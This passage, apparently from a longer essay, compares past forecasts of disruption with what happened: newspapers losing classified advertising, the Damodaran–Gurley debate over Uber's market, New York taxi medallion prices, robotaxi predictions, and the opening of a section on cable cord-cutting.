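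Knight Ridder's chief executive also correctly identified online classified ads as a threat. Soon after Tony Ridder took over in 1995, a group of his editors asked what kept him awake at night, and he answered "electronic classified." The chain's classified revenue grew 13 percent that year.

The company did act on Ingle's report. Mercury Center opened on America Online in 1993 and moved to the web in January 1995. Ingle then got all of the chain's papers online within a year and helped bring nine newspaper companies together in New Century Network, a joint venture to share articles and sell national advertising. The partners couldn't agree on much and voted 5–4 to close it in 1998, with Ingle in the majority. Inside Knight Ridder, publishers with quarterly profit targets resisted his plans to pool their websites and advertising, and Ridder moved him to another job. Ingle also says he wanted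 to buy a controlling stake in eBay in 1996 and that Ridder declined.

From 2000 to 2003, the Mercury News's annual revenue from job advertisements fell 85 percent, from $121.5 million to $17.9 million. The dot-com crash accounts for part of the drop, since the paper's best customers were technology companies that had stopped hiring.

It is unclear whether a bolder Knight Ridder would have done better. Columbia Journalism Review's history suggests that Mercury Center had found a solution without noticing it, because early users gladly paid extra for archives and a personalized clipping service. But the web service took in only $120,000 in May 1995, when the printed paper was earning roughly $20 million a month. By the middle of the next decade the whole chain's online revenue had reached $200 million a year, which was substantial but still small for a company whose revenue had passed $3 billion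 in 1999. Ingle himself decided that the internet had developed too slowly for the company, which started early but couldn't sustain the losses for long enough. Like Kodak, Knight Ridder had a correct warning that was hard to use, because Ingle's report came about ten years before classified revenue collapsed.

### The warning at the Washington Post

Robert Kaiser, managing editor of the Washington Post, wrote a memo to his colleagues on August 6, 1992, after a conference that Apple had organized in Japan. He warned that they were swimming in an "electronic sea" where they could be devoured, or ignored as an anachronism. He urged them to start an electronic newspaper and an electronic classified section at once. Ihle (2025) reprints nearly all of the memo on the website of the German newspaper taz.

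He gave a specific example for the classifieds. A parent looking for a reliable car for a student would rather have a list of all small cars with under 60,000 miles for $5,000 to $7,000 than the columns the Post then printed. This example shows why classifieds were more exposed than news. A computer can search them, and they are just as useful without the articles.

But Kaiser wanted the Post to design the product and then hold it back until launching it would make more money or deter a competitor. That plan assumed the Post would still control the timing and that electronic classifieds would be worth about as much as printed ones. The memo doesn't mention the possibility that a rival might offer classifieds for free. Kaiser did estimate that a baseball column could earn $75,000 if 1.5 million fans each paid a nickel.

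He was right to doubt the computer people's belief that everyone wanted to edit their own newspaper, at least in the form they described, but he underestimated how much of the sorting would eventually be done by software. He also relayed an Apple executive's forecast that by 2000 cheap computers would have a billion bits of memory, carry out a billion instructions a second and send a billion bits a second. Potts (2014), in *A vision into the future of newspapers*, says that all of this happened pretty much on schedule. That is a fair description of memory and processors, but most homes online in 2000 still used dial-up connections more than ten thousand times slower than the forecast.

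Potts, a Post reporter, read Kaiser's memo and spent a weekend building a prototype electronic newspaper. The board liked it and set up a digital division, which later spent hundreds of millions of dollars. By Potts's account, the company also passed up early investments in America Online, Netscape, eBay and Google. Dan Froomkin, a former editor of the paper's website, wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2013 that Kaiser and the publisher, Don Graham, had both seen that protecting the classifieds mattered most to the company, but that neither the paper nor the website managed to protect them.

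Kaiser reported that he found no one at the conference who would predict the demise of the newspaper. The people he met came from Apple, Viacom and the MIT Media Lab and had no newspapers to defend, so the industry's confidence in 1992 wasn't just wishful thinking.

### Gilder and Crichton

In Japan, Kaiser met the technology writer George Gilder, who told him that the Post could drive the television networks out of the news business. Gilder (1993) made the argument publicly the next year in *Digital Dark Horse*, writing that computers would soon "blow away" broadcast television but posed "no such threat to newspapers." He reasoned that newspaper readers already choose what to read and in what order, as computer users do, while television viewers watch whatever is broadcast. Text also needs far less capacity to send than video.

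Gilder expected a portable tablet with a screen as sharp as print, at an acceptable price, within three or four years. Apple's iPad went on sale in 2010, about thirteen years after that deadline. He also calculated that dropping paper and trucks could save Knight Ridder about $700 million, which he put at between half and two thirds of its costs. The company's 1991 revenue was $2.26 billion, so the share was probably nearer a third.

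Gilder's larger mistake was about who would benefit from cheap distribution. Presses and trucks were a large expense for newspapers, but they also kept competitors out. Gilder knew that advertising supplied about 80 percent of many papers' revenue, and he correctly predicted that advertisements matched to a reader's interests would work better than printed ones, but Google ended up selling many of these matched advertisements. He also had the ranking of newspapers and television backward. In 2008 the media investment bank Veronis Suhler Stevenson projected that broadcast television would pass newspapers that year as the largest advertising medium, according to Radio World.

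The novelist Michael Crichton took the opposite view. In an April 1993 speech, which he adapted for Wired magazine, he said the mass media would likely be gone within ten years, "Vanished, without a trace," according to the text in Elon University's archive of predictions. He singled out the New York Times and the commercial television networks. Crichton thought that American news was a badly made product, that software agents would assemble a personal front page for each reader, and that people would pay for very high-quality information.

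In 2002, a year before Michael Crichton's deadline for the death of the Times, Jack Shafer judged in Slate's *Who You Calling Mediasaurus?* that the paper had escaped it. By 2008 newspapers were in serious trouble, and Shafer wrote in *Michael Crichton, Vindicated* that the forecast now looked on target. But it was wrong by the date Crichton gave. Advertising revenue in 2003 was still within about a tenth of its 2000 level, and the Times is still publishing today. Shafer's second verdict credits Crichton with the right direction and excuses the wrong date, which is too generous because the date was the most striking part of the forecast.

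Crichton and Gilder both reasoned mainly from how people would read the news. So they had little to say about the help-wanted pages, which needed no improvement in journalism or in screens before a website could replace them. (Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, in a 1993 memo about many industries, paid more attention to who would lose money.)

### How much of it was Craigslist

Newmark's listings became Craigslist, which critics often call the newspaper killer. That claim is hard to test with national totals because broadband, search engines and job sites such as Monster.com spread in the same years. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu got around this problem by using Craigslist's city-by-city expansion. Craigslist served only the San Francisco area until 2000, then added nine cities that year and four in each of the next two years.

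Seamans and Zhu (2011), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, describe the design. They marked a newspaper as dependent on classifieds if its list of staff included a classified advertising manager. Then they compared what happened after Craigslist arrived in the paper's county:

effect = (change at papers with a classified manager) − (change at papers without one)

Monster.com reached every city at once, so the study also allowed the effect of each year to differ between the two groups of papers. This keeps the damage done by national sites out of the estimate.

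According to NYU Stern's summary, *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, papers that depended on classifieds cut their classified rates by 20.7 percent. Their subscription prices rose 3.3 percent, circulation fell 4.4 percent, and display advertising rates fell 3.1 percent. The damage spread from classified advertising to readership and then to display advertising, though the later effects were much smaller. A paper that earns less advertising revenue per reader has less reason to keep its subscription price low, and a paper with fewer readers can't charge as much for display ads.

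Djourelova and her colleagues later did a similar study of more than 1,500 newspapers and found a different explanation for how losing classifieds affected readership. They found no significant change in subscription prices. Instead, papers that relied on classifieds cut about 14 percent of their newsroom and management jobs, and the cuts fell disproportionately on political editors. Circulation then fell, mostly among people interested in news. Many readers seem to have left because the paper got worse, not because they could find classifieds elsewhere. Craigslist had no significant effect on how many papers stayed open.

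In the published version of *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, Seamans and Zhu estimate that Craigslist saved buyers of classified advertisements $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007. That averages about $0.6 billion a year, or 3 percent of what newspapers earned from classifieds in 2000. By 2010 the industry's yearly classified revenue had fallen by about $14 billion. Buyers' savings aren't the same as newspapers' losses, and the method leaves out harm that fell equally on both groups of newspapers. Still, the gap is so wide that Craigslist can hardly be the main cause of the decline.

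An estimate from Craigslist's home market supports the same conclusion. Inman's *Craigslist pounds newspapers* (2004) reports that the consulting firm Classified Intelligence estimated that Craigslist had cost San Francisco Bay Area papers $50 million to $65 million in job advertising. The Mercury News alone earned $104 million less from job advertisements in 2003 than in 2000. Even if the consultants' figure was for a single year and the Mercury News bore all of it, Craigslist would explain at most about 60 percent of that paper's loss. Since the late 1990s, employers such as Cisco and Netscape had been telling the Mercury News's publisher that they were starting to prefer the web, and the site that worried him was Monster.com.

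Nationally, classifieds made up 40 percent of newspaper advertising revenue in 2000 and about 60 percent of the advertising revenue lost by 2010. A forecaster who predicted the decline in classifieds exactly would have missed the other $9 billion a year in lost advertising.

### Forecasts with numbers

Consultants, bankers and market researchers published yearly forecasts of newspaper revenue, which can be compared with actual revenue. In 2001 the investment bank Veronis Suhler expected total spending on newspapers to reach $79 billion in 2005, according to Writers Write's *Veronis Suhler Forecasts Media and Publishing Industry Rebound*. In 2005 the same firm expected advertising in traditional media to grow by 4.2 percent a year until 2009, Cablefax reported.

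PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) was only a little more cautious. In its 2005 outlook, it forecast that newspaper advertising would grow by 3.7 percent a year to 2009, according to Newswatch's *Magazines set for 5.5 percent global growth* (2005). PwC knew that classifieds were moving online, but for the United States it expected this only to slow the growth of print classifieds, with advertising on newspapers' own websites cushioning the loss, as The Media Leader's *Entertainment industry continues to enjoy strong performance* reports. Worldwide, its analysts saw "strength in classified ads", in the words of techpartner.news' *Media, entertainment to see faster growth*.

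The newspaper outcomes in the table are the Newspaper Association of America's yearly counts. PwC's figure covers only print because its definition of the newspaper market, given in Newswatch's *The news for newspapers* (2005), excludes advertising on newspapers' websites. The two forecasts from December 2005 come from Newswatch's *Forecaster caution on ad spending* (2005).

| Forecast for the United States | Outcome | Ratio error |
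|---|---|---|
| $79 billion from advertisers and readers in 2005 (Veronis Suhler, 2001) | about $60 billion | 1.3 |
| Advertising up 3.2% in 2005 (the newspaper association, December 2005) | up about 2.5% | 1.01 |
| Advertising up 3% in 2006 (an advertising forecaster, December 2005) | roughly flat | 1.03 |
| Print advertising up 3.7% a year, from $46.7 billion in 2004 to $56 billion in 2009 (PwC, 2005) | $24.8 billion | 2.3 |

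Veronis Suhler may have counted some weekly papers that the association didn't, which would make its error somewhat smaller. It isn't certain that PwC's 3.7 percent was for the United States rather than the world, but this makes little difference, because the ratio would still be 2.2 at 3.3 percent, PwC's worldwide rate for newspaper revenue of all kinds. A forecast of no change from 2004 would have had a ratio of 1.9, which is better than PwC's.

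The recession that began in December 2007 explains some of this, and PwC could hardly have foreseen it in 2005. But print advertising had already fallen to $42.2 billion in 2007, compared with about $52 billion at PwC's rate, and it didn't recover after the recession. The recession probably brought forward losses that would otherwise have taken several more years.

The one-year forecasts have very low ratio errors, but almost any guess about next year's revenue lands within a few percent. The important question in December 2005 was whether growth was about to stop, and the forecasters missed that it was. So did the publishers, who told investors that month to expect modest growth in 2006 (AP 2005), while the Tribune Company was cutting 900 jobs. *The U.S. newspaper industry's relationship with online media 1980-2005* (Herndon 2010) describes an industry that had worried about its future for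 decades while still making large profits. With that history, the industry was unlikely to see a flat year as a turning point.

Forecasts of online advertising were much more accurate. In 2005 the research firm Forrester predicted that American companies would spend $26 billion on online advertising and marketing in 2010, and said that many were paying for it by spending less on newspapers and other traditional media. The online industry's own count for 2010 was $26 billion. Newspaper advertising also came to $26 billion that year, less than half of what PwC's growth rate implied. The mistake was to believe that newspapers could keep growing alongside online advertising, or would get a good share of it. Between 2005 and 2009 their websites gained about $0.7 billion in yearly advertising revenue, while their printed editions lost more than $22 billion.

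According to Adweek's *Global Media Outlook*, PwC had changed its view enough by 2007 to predict that American spending on internet advertising and access would pass spending on newspapers in 2009. The forecast was useful, but newspaper advertising was already falling when PwC made it.

### Forecasts made with money

The price paid for a newspaper company is also a forecast of its profits, and a useful one because a buyer who is wrong loses money. In 1993, the year Crichton predicted that the New York Times would be gone within a decade, the paper's parent company bought the Boston Globe for $1.1 billion. It sold the Globe in 2013 for $70 million, according to the Shorenstein Center's oral history of digital news.

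The sale price divided by the purchase price is 0.06, but that ratio isn't a fair score because it leaves out the twenty years of profits the company also collected. To return 10 percent a year, the Globe needed to produce about $128 million in cash every year for twenty years, in addition to the $70 million from its sale. By 2009 it was losing so much money that the company threatened to close it.

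Investors could be just as wrong by overvaluing newspapers' websites. Early in 2000 Goldman Sachs valued Knight Ridder's digital division at $547 million, ahead of a planned share sale. The division had brought in $31 million in 1999 and was losing money. Dan Finnigan, whom Ridder had hired to run it, remembers snickering at the valuation. Technology stocks crashed that April, and the company never sold the shares.

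In the 2006 sale of Knight Ridder, both sides acted on a forecast about newspapers. Bruce Sherman, a fund manager, had put 14 percent of his fund into newspaper shares, including a 19 percent stake in Knight Ridder. When the shares fell, he pushed the company to sell itself. McClatchy, a smaller newspaper chain, bought it for $4.5 billion by one account and $4.1 billion by another. The accounts probably differ because part of the price was in McClatchy shares, which were falling too. McClatchy quickly resold the Mercury News and three other papers for $1 billion. Sherman had misjudged newspapers when he bought the shares, but he was right to get out. McClatchy, an incumbent that knew the business as well as anyone, filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

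The Pew Research Center estimates that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell 80 percent between 2000 and 2022, to $9.8 billion. By then readers were a larger source of revenue than advertisers, paying $11.6 billion, slightly more than in 2000 before adjusting for inflation. Much of the money from readers goes to a few national papers. The New York Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, most of them digital. People were willing to pay for better information, as Crichton predicted, but he did not expect the Times to be the one selling it.

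## Taxis: how large the new market would be

Uber, founded in San Francisco in 2009, runs an app that matches riders with drivers who use their own cars, and it keeps part of each fare. In June 2014 investors put in $1.2 billion at a valuation of $17 billion, when Uber's yearly revenue was perhaps $300 million. Whether that valuation made sense depended mostly on the size of Uber's addressable market, meaning all the yearly spending its product could compete for. Two public estimates of that market appeared within weeks of each other. The higher one was a range, and its top was thirteen times the lower estimate. The lower estimate proved far too small, even for rides alone. The higher one led to a figure close to Uber's eventual size, but it relied heavily on people giving up their cars, and nearly half of Uber's business turned out to be delivering food and other goods.

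### A tenth of the world's taxi fares

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, started from what people already spent on taxis and limousines. He put Tokyo at $20 billion to $25 billion a year, Britain at $14 billion and the United States at $11 billion, and then judged that the rest of the world added $50 billion, for a total of about $100 billion. So half of the market was a guess. He expected it to grow by 6 percent a year, about twice as fast as the established markets had been growing, and to reach $183 billion in 2024. Uber would win a tenth of it and keep 20 percent of each fare:

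revenue = market × Uber's share of the market × Uber's cut of each fare

At the market's 2014 size, this gives revenue of $2 billion. Damodaran's forecast for ten years later was $3.6 billion.

He meant his other assumptions to be generous. Operating profit would settle at 40 percent of revenue, near the top of the range for technology companies, and each dollar invested would bring in five dollars of new revenue. He discounted future profits at 12 percent a year, falling toward 8 percent as the company matured, and allowed a 10 percent chance that Uber would fail and be worth nothing. He arrived at a value of $5.9 billion, about a third of the investors' figure.

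Damodaran also worked out what it would take to justify a $17 billion valuation. The market would have to be about three times as large as he estimated, or Uber's share at least twice as large. He considered this improbable, though he admitted that he had only just downloaded the app and had never taken an Uber.

### Gurley's larger market

Bill Gurley, an early Uber investor who sat on its board, replied on Above the Crowd in July 2014 that past spending on taxis was a poor measure of the market for something better and cheaper. He offered AT&T's mobile phone forecast as an example of the same mistake. He expected Uber to draw in people who rarely took taxis, such as suburban couples going out to dinner, parents sending children to activities and travelers who would otherwise rent a car. He thought this could make the market for hired cars three to six times as large as the old one.

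Gurley's second source of demand, car ownership, was much bigger. The world had about a billion cars, and the American Automobile Association estimated that owning one cost $9,000 a year. Gurley lowered that to $6,000, for a total of $6 trillion a year. He supposed that services like Uber might take between 2.5 and 12.5 percent of this spending. He then asked what share of the combined market Uber would need for its customers to spend $250 billion a year, 25 times the value of Damodaran's 10 percent share in 2014.

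| | Damodaran, 2014 market | Gurley, lowest case | Gurley, case he thought likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired cars | $100 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| Replacing owned cars | none | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| Total market | $100 billion | $450 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Uber's share | 10% | 56% | about 21% |
| Spending through Uber | $10 billion | $250 billion | $250 billion |

His highest case, with hired cars at $600 billion and 12.5 percent of ownership costs, brings the total market to about $1.3 trillion.

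Gurley defended the larger shares by citing a network effect, in which a service becomes more useful to each customer as others join. More riders attract more drivers, so cars arrive sooner, and drivers spend less of each hour waiting. A driver who needs to earn $30 an hour has to charge $15 a ride at two rides an hour, but only $10 at three. Lower fares then attract more riders.

Gurley's best evidence came from San Francisco. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, said that research from the company's early days had put all taxi and limousine spending in the city at $120 million a year, and that by June 2014 Uber alone took in a "healthy multiple" of that. No outsider could check the claim, but if it was true, the size of the old market didn't limit how large the new one could be. Gurley also noted that San Francisco had about 600 black cars (the chauffeured sedans Uber first used) when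 Uber started there in 2010, and that more than 600 were active on Uber by October 2012. He took this to mean that Uber had already matched the city's whole historic market, but this comparison is much weaker because Damodaran's market also included ordinary taxis.

Gurley assured readers that demand was highly sensitive to price. It would have had to be extraordinarily sensitive for lower fares alone to triple the market. If demand has a constant elasticity *e*, so that a 1 percent price cut brings about *e* percent more rides, then total spending changes by this factor:

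change in spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *e*)

For a 30 percent price cut to triple spending, *e* would have to be about 4. In the first year of Britain's penny post, *e* was about 0.5, which is why revenue fell. In 2016 the economist Peter Cohen and colleagues used Uber's data to estimate elasticities of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. They measured riders' immediate reactions to a higher price on the screen, and people surely respond more to years of lower fares, but 4 is far above those estimates. Most of the growth Gurley expected had to come from better service and from places where taxis had been scarce.

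Much of Uber's American business has come from outside the busiest urban areas. Uber reported in its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that trips within its top 20 American cities made up only 30 percent of what its American customers spent. In New York, three quarters of its trips started or ended outside Manhattan.

### Damodaran's answer

Damodaran replied within days in *Possible, Plausible and Probable* (2014). He conceded that Gurley knew Uber's real numbers, had his own money at stake and had often been right about young companies. But he wrote that directors tend to believe the best of companies they help run, and that investors who can't easily sell become attached to their story.

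Damodaran and Gurley disagreed mainly about how to value things that might happen. Damodaran thought Uber might replace car ownership, but he considered the possibility too distant and vague to count as part of its market. He valued the chance at $2 billion to $3 billion. Gurley had cited reports that young Americans were losing interest in cars, and Damodaran pointed out that there were almost as many reports of young people moving back in with their parents. Both trends might simply mean that young people were short of money.

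He also questioned the network effect, because having many drivers in New York makes Uber better for New Yorkers but doesn't help a rider in Miami. He thought different companies might therefore win in different cities, and he was largely right. Between 2016 and 2018 Uber gave its businesses in China, Russia and Southeast Asia to local rivals in exchange for stakes in those companies. It remained the leader in the United States, where most of Gurley's evidence came from.

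### What Uber became

Uber's "gross bookings" are everything customers spend through it, including the part that goes to drivers and restaurants. A summary of its accounts by marketinference.pages.dev (2026) puts gross bookings at $193.5 billion for 2025, up 19 percent, and revenue at $52.0 billion, up 18 percent. Those growth rates imply gross bookings of about $163 billion and revenue of about $44 billion for 2024, the year of Damodaran's forecast. Rides made up 52 percent of gross bookings in the last quarter of 2024, according to Uber. At that share, rides would have been about $84 billion for the whole year.

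In the third quarter of 2026, the most recent with figures, Uber had gross bookings of $59.8 billion and revenue of $14.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, noted for the research firm Morningstar that delivery bookings were within $1 billion of ride bookings. Freight accounts for a little over $1 billion a quarter, so ride bookings were running at about $118 billion a year.

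| Forecast | Outcome | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| Customers spend $18 billion in 2024 (Damodaran) | $163 billion | 0.11 |
| The same, counting only rides | about $84 billion | 0.21 |
| Uber keeps 20% of spending (Damodaran) | 27% in 2024 | 0.74 |
| Revenue of $3.6 billion in 2024 (Damodaran) | $44 billion | 0.08 |
| Operating profit is 40% of revenue (Damodaran) | 9% in late 2026 | 4.2 |
| Customers spend $250 billion, no date (Gurley) | $239 billion a year in late 2026 | 1.05 |
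| The same, counting only rides | about $118 billion a year | 2.1 |

Damodaran's revenue error is the product of the errors in spending and in Uber's cut, because he multiplied those quantities to get revenue. In logarithms they add up: −0.96 for spending and −0.13 for the cut make −1.09. Nearly all of the miss was therefore about how much people would spend. (The 27 percent somewhat overstates Uber's real cut, because in 2024 the company counted whole fares as revenue in some countries, including Britain.)

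His optimism about profitability made up for some of this, so his profit forecast can look much better than the forecasts that went into it. His assumptions imply an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in 2024. Uber made that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but on far more revenue than he expected, and it didn't report a full year of operating profit until 2023.

Gurley deserves less credit than his near-perfect score would normally earn. He chose $250 billion because it was 25 times Damodaran's figure, then argued that it was plausible. He gave no date for reaching it. He also said his case did not depend on logistics or other new services, but without delivery Uber has reached less than half of his figure. A reader commenting under Damodaran's reply did suggest that Uber might deliver parcels, and said it was delivering ice cream in Dublin that day.

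Gurley was nevertheless right about the most important point. Uber's rides alone now bring in more each year than Damodaran estimated for all the world's taxis and limousines in 2014, although inflation accounts for part of the difference. Lyft, China's Didi and many other companies make the market larger still. Damodaran's method would have worked for a company that took customers from taxis without changing how often people hired a car.

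Szumski judged the shares fairly priced at about $76. Uber's total profit and profit per share imply roughly 2.05 billion shares, so the company was worth around $155 billion. To compare the 2014 valuations fairly with this 2026 figure, we have to add the return that investors would demand in the meantime. At 12 percent a year, Damodaran's $5.9 billion would have grown to about $24 billion and the investors' $17 billion to about $69 billion. The investors' estimate was clearly the better one, even though the early investors gained less than the company's growth in value suggests, because Uber also raised a lot of money by selling new shares after 2014.

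### Did people give up their cars?

Few Americans seem to have replaced their cars with Uber. The Federal Highway Administration counted about 260 million registered vehicles in the United States in 2014 and about 285 million in 2023. Over the same period, the share of households without a car fell from about 9 percent to a little over 8 percent.

National totals could hide ride-hailing's effect on car ownership if cheap credit or a growing population pushed ownership up at the same time. Jacob Ward and colleagues therefore compared places before and after Uber or Lyft arrived. In 2019, using state data, they found that vehicle registrations per person fell by about 3 percent. In 2021, using data for urban areas, they found an average rise of 0.7 percent, perhaps partly because some people bought cars to drive for the apps. Neither result is close to the decline that Gurley's larger cases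 required.

Uber's own size also sets a rough limit on how much spending on car ownership it has replaced. If all the money people now spend on its rides would otherwise have gone to owning a car, it would amount to 2 percent of Gurley's $6 trillion. In reality, much of that money pays for rides that replace taxis or buses, or for trips people wouldn't otherwise have taken. Including Uber's competitors would raise the figure, but probably not to the 10 percent in the case Gurley thought likely. Damodaran's judgment that this market was possible but not probable has held up for twelve years.

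### What a taxi medallion was worth

A New York taxi medallion is a metal plate on a cab's hood that gives its owner the right to pick up passengers who hail the cab on the street. The city issued 11,787 medallions in 1937 and had only 13,605 in 2014. Gurley cited medallion prices, which had passed $1 million in some cities, as proof that there were too few taxis and fares were too high. Medallion owners and their lenders saw the same prices as evidence of a safe investment.

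Brian Rosenthal of the New York Times reported in 2019 that the price of a medallion in the city rose from about $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed. That is hard to justify by what a medallion earned. The value of a steady income that grows forever is:

price = yearly income ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If a medallion earned its owner $20,000 a year after paying for a driver's time, a buyer who paid $200,000 required a return 10 percentage points above the rate at which they expected that income to grow, while a buyer who paid $1 million required only 2 points above it. Falling interest rates could explain some of the change, but buyers at the higher price also had to believe that income would grow for decades or that somebody else would later pay more for the medallion.

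The lenders relied heavily on the second belief. Rosenthal found that many of them asked for little or no down payment and made loans that drivers could not realistically repay from fares. The loans often came due within a few years, and drivers then had to refinance, which worked as long as the medallion had gained value. The city also encouraged buyers, with advertisements that called medallions "better than the stock market". In November 2013, two and a half years after Uber began operating in New York, the city auctioned new medallions for more than $1 million each.

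They were wrong partly because they misjudged what a medallion protected. It gave taxis a monopoly on street hails, but anyone with a different and easily obtained license could drive passengers who had booked ahead. Passengers used to book by phoning a car service and waiting. Once they could summon a car by smartphone in five minutes, a booked ride was almost as quick as a hailed one, and New York did not limit the number of those cars until 2018. Damodaran, too, had expected regulation to slow Uber down.

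By 2018 medallions were selling for less than $200,000, so even a buyer in 2014 who expected the price only to hold had a ratio error of more than 5. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by the time Rosenthal published his investigation. Federal regulators took over Melrose Credit Union, one of the largest medallion lenders, in 2017 and closed it the next year. Their inspector general estimated that the failures of three credit unions specializing in medallion loans cost the deposit insurance fund about $765 million. In 2021 the city agreed to back a deal that reduced many owners' debts to $170,000.

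Rosenthal reasonably blames the lending more than Uber. Medallion prices had risen fivefold while incomes stayed almost flat, so prices would probably have fallen anyway. But Uber and Lyft also took many of the taxis' customers, which made it much harder for drivers to keep up their loan payments and for prices to recover. The losses came from both a credit bubble and a missed disruption, and the price alone isn't enough to separate the two precisely.

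### Robotaxis

Executives and consultants overestimated how quickly self-driving cars would spread, at the same time as lenders were underestimating Uber. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, forecast that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would almost end in major American cities by 2025. *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030*, published in May 2017 by James Arbib and Tony Seba of the think tank RethinkX, went further. It forecast that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95 percent of the passenger miles Americans travel by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving the technology.

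Zimmer's first deadline passed in 2021 with almost no driverless rides on Lyft. The company sold its self-driving division that year, a few months after Uber had agreed to give up its own. His second deadline passed with more cars on American roads than when he made the forecast. In February 2026, more than four years after the first deadline, Uber estimated that self-driving cars provided 0.1 percent of the world's app-based rides. Zimmer had forecast more than half, and although he was writing only about Lyft, his forecast looks very poor by comparison.

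Robotaxis now carry a lot of people in some places. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas. In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in a single week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites data from California's regulator showing that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

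RethinkX's deadline is still four years away, but robotaxis are far from the 95 percent of miles it forecast. Waymo carried passengers for about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter, an annual rate of about 70 million. That is about 0.002 percent of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Even if all the robotaxis in the country cover ten times as many miles with passengers as Waymo does in California, the ratio of robotaxi miles to all other miles would have to grow nearly eighteenfold every year for robotaxis to reach a 95 percent share by the end of 2030. When digital cameras replaced film cameras, the equivalent ratio grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and a camera costs far less to replace than a car.

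Arbib and Seba could answer that their ten years begin only with regulatory approval, which they had expected around 2020. The United States still has no single approval from which to count the ten years. Some states allow paid driverless rides, while New York City, Boston and Chicago lack permissive rules. People may therefore never agree on a deadline for the forecast, although Arbib and Seba did put 2030 in their headline claim.

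They argued that owning a car would soon make little sense because, by 2021, a mile in a robotaxi would cost between a tenth and a quarter as much as a mile in a newly bought car. In early 2026, Uber estimated that robotaxi rides cost at least 15 percent more than its standard service in San Francisco and about 20 percent less in Los Angeles, and neither price is low enough to persuade many people to sell their cars.

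Part of the reason is that a robotaxi costs money even when nobody is riding in it. In Austin, Uber found that demand on a typical Monday was 45 percent of Saturday's, and that demand at the quietest times of day fell to about 5 percent of the week's peaks. A company that owns enough cars for Saturday night leaves most of them idle on Monday morning, while human drivers can stay at home. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing for new areas and recovering from a pause in freeway service.

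Uber's forecasts about robotaxis also call for some caution, because Uber is now an incumbent with shareholders to reassure. It expects self-driving cars to remain a very small part of the market "for many years to come", and argues that they will bring in new riders instead of taking Uber's existing ones. Gurley made much the same argument for Uber in 2014, using San Francisco as his evidence. Uber now says that trends in San Francisco cannot be extrapolated elsewhere, but it also cites its own faster growth there as evidence that robotaxis enlarge the market.

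How long "many years" lasts depends on a growth rate that nobody knows. If the ratio of robotaxi rides to other app-based rides grew by 50 percent a year from 0.1 percent in early 2026, robotaxis would provide half of all app-based rides in about 2043. If the ratio doubled every year, they would reach half in 2036.

Waymo's investors are betting on something closer to the faster path. They have valued the company at $126 billion (Hong, 2026). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Even if Waymo earned all of that revenue, its valuation would be about 85 times its annualized revenue, compared with 57 times for Uber in June 2014.

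## Cable television: when subscribers would leave and how many

Journalists were announcing the death of American cable television in 2005, eight years before the pay TV industry first lost subscribers over a full year. Analysts who called these reports exaggerated were right for most of a decade. But once subscribers began leaving in large numbers, most forecasters greatly underestimated how many would go. Traditional pay TV, delivered by cable, satellite or telephone companies, peaked at 101 million households in 2012, according to S&P Global's *Has streaming hurt or helped TV revenue?* (2025). By early 2026 it had about 41 million.

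### The bundle and the cord

A pay TV operator sells each household a bundle of dozens or hundreds of channels for one monthly price, including many that nobody in the house watches. The operator pays each channel's owner a fee for every subscriber who gets the channel, so Disney collects money for its sports channel, ESPN, from millions of people who never watch sports. Channel owners also sell advertising, and they usually require operators to carry their small channels to get the popular ones.

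Cord-cutting means canceling the bundle and watching television some other way, usually online. Craig Moffett, probably the best-known cable industry securities analyst, told Congress in *Testimony of Craig Moffett* (2018) that the term "isn't quite accurate". People who cancel their channels usually keep the cable itself for internet service.

Some subscribers who cancel cable then buy a virtual bundle, which delivers much the same live channels over the internet through a service such as YouTube TV. Research firms disagree about whether to count these people as cord cutters. Antenna leaves them out, as StreamTV Insider's *Which SVODs did cord cutters subscribe to in Q1* explains. eMarketer includes them, because its pay TV figures cover only cable, satellite and telephone companies, according to TV Tech's *Pay-TV to Lose Most Subscribers Ever in 2020* (2020).

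### Forecasts and outcomes

The 2005 headlines followed the news that Apple's iTunes store would sell the hit series *Desperate Housewives*, according to Eggerton, in *Moffett*. In the same period, David Zaslav, then a president at NBCUniversal, told a conference that "the world isn't changing" and that cable would be the main way people got their programs (Cablefax).

In 2010 pay TV lost subscribers in some quarters, and investors began to worry again. Moffett wrote that "real-world evidence of cord-cutting remains scant" and blamed the losses on the economy. Fewer people were setting up new households, and stagnant incomes threatened to make pay TV unaffordable. The losses also looked worse next to 2009, when the switch to digital broadcasting had brought in a one-time wave of customers.

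Netflix, which had started streaming films and television in 2007, took the same view. In a 2011 letter to investors quoted by Cablefax, its managers reasoned that if online video were driving people to cancel, cancellations should have risen as online viewing doubled. Instead, pay TV was growing again. They expected cord-cutting to be "minimal to non-existent". They were right about that year, but Netflix licensed its programs from channel owners and had a strong reason to reassure them.

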